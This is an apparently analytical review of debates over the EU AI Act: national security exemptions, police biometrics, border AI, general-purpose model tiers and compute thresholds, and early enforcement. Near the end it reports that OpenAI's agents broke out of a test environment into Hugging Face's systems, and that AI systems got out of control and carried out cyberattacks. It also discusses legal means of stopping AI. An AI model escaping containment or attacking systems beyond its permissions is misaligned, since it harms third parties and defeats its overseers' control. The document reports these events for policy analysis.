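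The governments can point to the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They can also reply that the Court was interpreting existing EU privacy law, whereas the lawmakers were deciding how far a new law should reach. Lawmakers don't have to regulate everything the treaties allow. Vogiatzoglou's word for what they did, "contravening", therefore seems too strong. Elsewhere in the post she says only that the exception "arguably" conflicts with the case law.

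Vogiatzoglou's practical objection is harder to answer. A developer cannot know in advance whether a customer will face threats to national security or to public security. The Court describes the former as serious and either present or foreseeable, and the latter as more general and permanent. If police also use the system, its provider must comply with the Act, so a company that wants to avoid the Act would have to build a separate version only for intelligence services. Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would be profitable. She also notes that data protection law still applies when an intelligence service gets personal data from private companies or the police.

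In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue that national security exemptions leave many uses of biometric surveillance largely unregulated.

### May the EU regulate police AI at all?

Some governments and scholars made the opposite complaint, that the EU was interfering in matters that belong to the member states. Peuker made this argument in an opinion for the German interior ministry. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it. It based most of the Act on its power over the internal market, but a ban on police searches does not make trade easier. The police rules on biometrics therefore rest on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur also explains in its guide *Prohibited practices*. That article allows data protection rules for national authorities when their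 activities "fall within the scope of Union law".

On a broad reading of those words, the EU can regulate data processing in any field where it has some policy, and it has had one on police cooperation since the Lisbon Treaty. Supporters of this reading add that separate data rules for domestic and cross-border cases would cause chaos. Peuker objects that almost every public authority processes personal data, so the EU could regulate nearly anything by calling it data protection. In his view, the EU must first have power over the activity itself and have used that power. Article 87 covers cooperation between the police forces of different countries, and Article 72 leaves internal security to the member states. On his reading, the EU would have no say when Frankfurt's police look for a local robber within the city. He also notes that EU free-movement law already treats domestic and cross-border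 cases differently, which he offers as a reply to the warning of chaos.

In the December 2024 series, Bettina Schoendorf-Haubold and Christopher Giogios defended the EU's power. They argued that Europe's common area of security and justice needs minimum standards for data protection, that the Act helps to secure fundamental rights, and that it leaves member states room to decide for themselves.

The third reason shows only that the EU used its power with restraint, not that it had the power. The first is stronger, because the EU's 2016 directive on police data also rests on Article 16 and covers purely domestic cases. If Peuker is right, much of that directive is invalid too, yet the Court of Justice has applied it to domestic police work without raising the problem. Still, the directive regulates how police handle data, while Article 5 of the AI Act forbids a method of investigation, so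 a court could accept the legal basis of the directive but doubt that of the ban.

### Borders and emotion recognition

The ban on live biometric identification barely applies to border checks. The Act does not count border control areas as publicly accessible spaces, an exclusion the Council had sought, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act leaves asylum seekers unprotected*. The Act classifies identification there as high-risk instead.

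Niovi Vavoula, in *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), feared that authorities would also stretch the exceptions to justify mass surveillance of migrants elsewhere. They could argue that migrants may be victims of trafficking, that their boats may be unsafe, or that they have breached immigration law, which many countries treat as a crime. The exception for crimes is narrower than she suggests, because it covers only offences listed in Annex II, a condition she leaves out, and irregular entry is not listed. Evelien Brouwer's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024) understates the exceptions, mentioning only the one for victims and missing persons, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

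Both authors make a stronger case about the high-risk rules. Normally two trained people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. The authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. AI used in the EU's large migration databases before August 2027 need not comply until the end of 2030. An asylum seeker who loses a case because of a false match may therefore have trouble finding out that a machine was involved, though the right to an explanation under Article 86 may help.

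Vavoula and Brouwer also criticise the treatment of lie detectors and emotion recognition. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot, an animated border guard interviewed travellers while software looked for signs of deception in their small facial movements. Vavoula wanted a complete ban, because facial expressions vary between cultures and do not reliably reveal what a person feels. The lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classified it as high-risk at borders. Annex III covers lie detectors only where other law permits their use, so the classification does not itself authorise them. But if the science is as weak as Vavoula argues, documentation and human oversight will not make these systems reliable. The lawmakers justified the workplace ban by the imbalance of power, which applies at least as much to an asylum interview.

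Vavoula concedes that AI could make decisions about migrants more neutral and consistent. She and Brouwer would add migration-forecasting software to the high-risk list, because a government can use a forecast to prepare reception centres or to stop people from arriving.

### What member states have done since

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. It confirmed that Article 5 does not itself give police the power to use live biometric identification, so they need a national law. Under the guidelines, a search still counts as live after a short delay if the person is probably still at the scene. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The ban on live identification covers only the use of such systems, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, so it does not stop companies from selling them.

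Hesse was the first German state to use the new leeway. The governing CDU and SPD argued that facial recognition would make stations safer and help police identify offenders faster, the newspaper Kurier reported in December 2024. Live identification began around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025, and a motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, called this a breach of the dam. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) brought a case before Frankfurt's administrative court on behalf of board members of an advice centre, who say the cameras may frighten clients away. The organisation argues that Hesse's law lacks the detailed rules on human oversight and reporting that Article 5 requires, and that its emergency power falls short of EU standards.

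France and Luxembourg have been more cautious. As Marius Kühne and Andreas Kanakakis describe in *Patchwork Policing* (2025), France allowed software to look for abandoned bags, unusual crowd movements and fires during the 2024 Olympics, but excluded biometric identification. The Constitutional Council later blocked an extension to 2027, but only on procedural grounds. Luxembourg permits automated analysis of police video in defined zones. Its law regulates the cameras but not their software, so the police could add functions later without new authorisation. Kühne and Kanakakis want common European rules for police AI. The Act lets each country adopt stricter rules, and in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan urged its government to do so.

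The state of Berlin has allowed its police to compare biometric data with publicly accessible material from the internet, such as images, since December 2025, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)*. Federal drafts from spring 2026 would let investigators do the same to identify or find suspects and witnesses, according to AlgorithmWatch (2026). A Verfassungsblog post, *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch"* (2026) ("But journalists are allowed to do it too"), objected that the draft did not specify which images police may use, how reliable the software must be or who checks the matches.

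A further difficulty is that Article 5(1)(e) of the Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. In Bundestag (2025), the parliament's research service examined how this ban affects police searches. Police would have to search the web without such a database, or show that the image collection was targeted.

The federal drafts would also let the migration office compare online images with the faces of asylum seekers who lack a valid passport, to establish their identity or nationality, even if they are not suspected of any crime. Article 26(10) requires approval only for searches in criminal investigations, so the Act would not oblige the office to ask a judge.

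## General-purpose AI models

The Commission built its proposal around AI systems with known uses, such as hiring tools and face-recognition cameras. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can rank job applicants, summarise a patient's file or write a birthday invitation. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) therefore find it hard to fit such a model into any of the Act's risk categories.

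The Council's position of December 2022 extended the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose. Providers were exempt only if they excluded all such uses in good faith. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) thought these rules were close to impossible to comply with. The provider of a chatbot would have to assess the risks of every conceivable use in hiring, medicine or credit, and plan a remedy for each, although most of those uses would never occur. It could not exclude those uses in good faith either, because it would know that some customer would try one. Hacker, Engel and Mauer expected only companies as rich as Google or Microsoft to cope, and wanted lawmakers to regulate concrete high-risk applications instead of the underlying model.

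In June 2023 the Parliament instead wrote rules for the models themselves. It wanted developers to deal with problems such as biased language before other companies built products on the models.

### The deadlock of November 2023

That autumn the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter duties for "high-impact" models only. Developers would have had to attack these models to find weaknesses before release (red-teaming) and submit to outside audits after it. On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules of this kind.

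Eight days later the three governments circulated a counter-proposal. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They wanted the law to regulate systems and their uses. Developers of foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose AI models, would follow a code of conduct based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed. For each model, the developer would publish a data sheet with technical information, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines.

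There were serious arguments for regulating applications rather than the models themselves. The same model can write a birthday invitation and rank job applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job, and the draft Act already covered it. Rules for the model would impose costs before anyone knew how it would be used. Industry also warned that such rules would stifle innovation and leave fewer competitors, which mattered to governments with only a few developers of their own. Hacker, Engel and Mauer had reached much the same conclusion about applications nine months earlier.

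In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Bareis replied that the plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from the developers to the thousands of small companies, public agencies and others that use their models. This is the best answer to the three governments, because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model can test the tool but usually cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. Any bias in the model may carry over to every product built on it. Friedl and Gil Gasiola made the same point, adding that these companies often lack the money and the technical means to fix such faults.

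Bareis attributed the governments' position to lobbying. The post cites campaign groups' findings that technology companies spent over 97 million euros a year on lobbying the EU institutions, and that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for public bodies. These figures help explain why policymakers listen to the industry, but not whether its argument was wrong. They also mainly concern American companies, whereas the post names Mistral and Aleph Alpha as the companies pressing the three governments.

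Bareis deals with this mismatch by counting both as "BigTech", alongside Meta and Alphabet. Hacker, writing eight days later, called them "smaller European providers", which is a better description because Mistral's founders had started the company only that spring. The label matters because one argument for leniency was that strict rules would hurt small European developers most. But a small company can have influence too. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

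The post is also wrong to say that the plan had no way to impose sanctions. Agence Europe reported that sanctions could follow, though only after repeated breaches of the code. Bareis's complaint about the lack of external checks was better founded, because the data sheets would have let outsiders read what a developer wrote about its model but not test the model itself.

### The two tiers in the final Act

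The December deal gave all general-purpose models a few binding duties and the most powerful ones several more. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model is distinct from the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on models such as GPT-4. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission identified general-purpose models by training with more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

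| | Every general-purpose model (Article 53) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Technical documentation for the AI Office; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training data | The same four, plus testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
| Open-source models | No duty to provide the two kinds of documentation | No exemption |

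Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk (Article 52).

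A rule of thumb gives the computing needed for training: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

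6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just below the threshold. Its provider has only the basic duties unless the Commission intervenes. With about 24 trillion tokens, the same model would cross the line.

### Is the threshold in the right place?

Hacker thought the compute threshold far too high. *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) opens with Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released two days after the deal and which equalled or beat the larger GPT-3.5 on many tests. Mixtral combines eight expert networks but uses only some of them for each token, so it needs less computing than its total size suggests. Hacker expected more small but powerful models, and argued that even those trained with around 10^24 FLOP posed safety and cybersecurity risks too great for self-regulation.

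Hacker therefore proposes binding safety duties for all foundation models, covering cybersecurity, red-teaming against illegal content, and content moderation. The moderation rules would borrow from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets users and recognised organisations report illegal material. Hacker argues that correcting a fault once in the model is cheaper than correcting it in a thousand products. He also cites a study that put compliance at about 1% of total development costs for models near 10^24 FLOP, an amount that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could also afford.

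That estimate does not apply to much smaller models. Testers and documentation cost money whatever a model's size, so if most of the expense is fixed, a developer with a tenth of the budget would spend closer to 10% of it on them. This is a reason to lighten the duties for smaller models, but not an objection to imposing them at 10^24.

The proposal is only partly consistent with the February paper in which Hacker and his colleagues argued that regulation should focus on applications and "not the pre-trained model itself". They objected above all to making developers foresee every possible use, which basic security and red-teaming do not require. They already wanted content moderation for large generative models, and thought that non-discrimination rules could apply to developers. But Hacker's emphasis had changed by December, when he regarded the model as the cheapest place to fix mistakes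 and rejected the self-regulation that the three governments had defended with an argument much like the paper's.

Friedl and Gil Gasiola objected to using computing power as the measure, as well as to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They argued that computing power is a technical property, while the law should be concerned with a model's effects on society. In February 2024 they estimated that fewer than a handful of models exceeded the threshold. Providers of other models had to document them but had no duty to reduce the risks of discrimination, unreliable answers or breaches of privacy.

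The lawmakers had practical reasons for counting FLOP. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, whereas a model's effects on society become visible only after people start using it. The threshold also creates only a presumption. The Commission can move it, or put a smaller model in the upper tier after considering, among other things, how many businesses and individuals use the model (Annex XIII). This power answers much of the objection about social impact, if the Commission uses it.

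Since then, far more models have crossed the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025, so the stricter rules no longer apply to just a few giants. Hacker's worry about smaller models has held up better. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet it performed about as well as leading models of its time.

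### Open-source models

The exemption for open-source models applies if the developer publishes the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The lawmakers reasoned that this openness partly serves the purpose of documentation. Friedl and Gil Gasiola agreed that open models help small competitors and let researchers look for dangers. But they thought the exemption left too much room for "open washing", where a large company calls its model open to profit from the work of unpaid developers, knowing that hardly anyone else can afford to run or reproduce it. They also wanted the EU to keep a way to forbid the open release of certain models, because criminals and propagandists can download them too.

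Hacker proposed such a prohibition, starting at about 10^23 FLOP or the performance of GPT-3.5. People could use models above that level only through servers that the provider controls and can monitor, at least until engineers learned to build in safeguards that users could not remove. In return, independent researchers would get access to closed models.

The reasoning is sound, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. But the Commission later chose the same figure, 10^23 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models, so Hacker's rule would have ended full open release for practically every model the chapter covers. European researchers and start-ups would have lost tools that most of them used harmlessly, while copies published elsewhere stayed online. The lawmakers instead withdrew the exemption from open models with systemic risk. Providers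 of such models must assess and reduce the dangers, but may still publish the models.

### The pacing problem

Hacker's proposals concerned the December 2023 text. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Emborg asked how any text could stay current. The legal scholar Gary Marchant had used the term "pacing problem" in 2011 for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. The AI Act had already fallen behind once, over general-purpose AI. Emborg noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

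Emborg concentrated on how lawmakers could speed up oversight, but did not want to rule out slowing down the technology. One of Emborg's two remedies was to let the Commission revise the high-risk list more freely through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission had asked only for power to change the uses listed under areas such as policing. The Parliament wanted to let it change the areas as well.

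The other remedy was a strong AI Office, based on a plan by the think tank The Future Society. The office would supervise providers of general-purpose AI and systems affecting more than 45 million people, stay in constant contact with developers, and be able to issue binding decisions.

Emborg acknowledged the objection that wider powers for the Commission mean less say for the elected Parliament and the national governments. She replied that a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, and that either can take the power back. This is correct, but a right to object gives them less control than a requirement that they approve. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so absences help the Commission. Emborg was less convincing on a second objection, that a changeable list would unsettle investors. She pointed to the billions that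 the EU was spending on AI, but public spending does not help a company predict which rules will apply next year.

The first remedy became law only in part. Under Article 7, the Commission can add, change and remove high-risk uses within the eight existing areas, but it cannot add a ninth area. That requires the full legislative procedure, which can be quick when the institutions agree. The Digital Omnibus, for example, took about eight months from proposal to law.

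The second remedy fared better. Friedl and Gil Gasiola regretted that lawmakers had made the AI Office part of the Commission instead of the independent body the Parliament had wanted, and they doubted that it would have enough money. But its remit has grown close to The Future Society's plan. The Office now supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, as well as models and the systems that their own providers build on them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. EU law classes a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million users. The doubts about resources remain. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36.

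### The Code of Practice and the first year of enforcement

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Three weeks earlier, the Commission published a Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted with more than 1,400 participants. Signing is voluntary and gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply.

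The Code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and requires their providers to examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable by the provider's own criteria, the provider must reduce it. The provider must also allow external evaluation, a requirement that was controversial.

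Gil Gasiola, who had criticised the Act with Friedl, was more hopeful in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), calling the Code "a promising step forward" that could make vague duties clearer. But a company that sets its own criteria can set them low, and the AI Office can challenge lax criteria only if its staff understand the model well enough.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

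The timetable resembled what Germany, France and Italy had wanted in 2023, with a code first and penalties only later. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules. But unlike in the three countries' plan, the law already bound companies that did not sign the code.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, order corrections and impose fines as high as those for high-risk systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

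In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI supervision enters the phase of real enforcement", 2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* ("AI attacks", 2026) reported that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control.

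Whether the Act covers such events is disputed. Providers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The institute thinks only the last category could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. If that category does not apply, a company may have no duty to report that its model has hacked another firm.

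### Legal means to stop an AI system

Verfassungsblog had already covered Emborg's other option, slowing the technology. In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Maas's *Paths Untaken* discussed delay and restraint as legal strategies in case advanced AI proved as dangerous as some feared. *The Law of Stop*, published on the blog on 19 October 2026, addresses the narrower problem of how to stop AI systems. It argues that slower development may give lawmakers time, which they should use to create legal and technical means of stopping these systems and to prepare for a stop that fails.

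The legal scholar Oren Perez makes the same case at length in a paper with the same main title. Perez argues that someone must have the authority to halt a system and that the law must settle what evidence justifies doing so. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Only seven of 39 laws and other governance documents contained binding requirements to stop. Unlike the count of documents, the 80% figure may overstate how rarely systems are stopped, because a system that someone halts in time may cause no harm and so not appear among the incidents.

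The AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure only for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed that duty along with the other high-risk duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission has a different power. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). This power concerns the European market, so it would not let the Commission halt the training of a model elsewhere or switch off copies that people have already downloaded.
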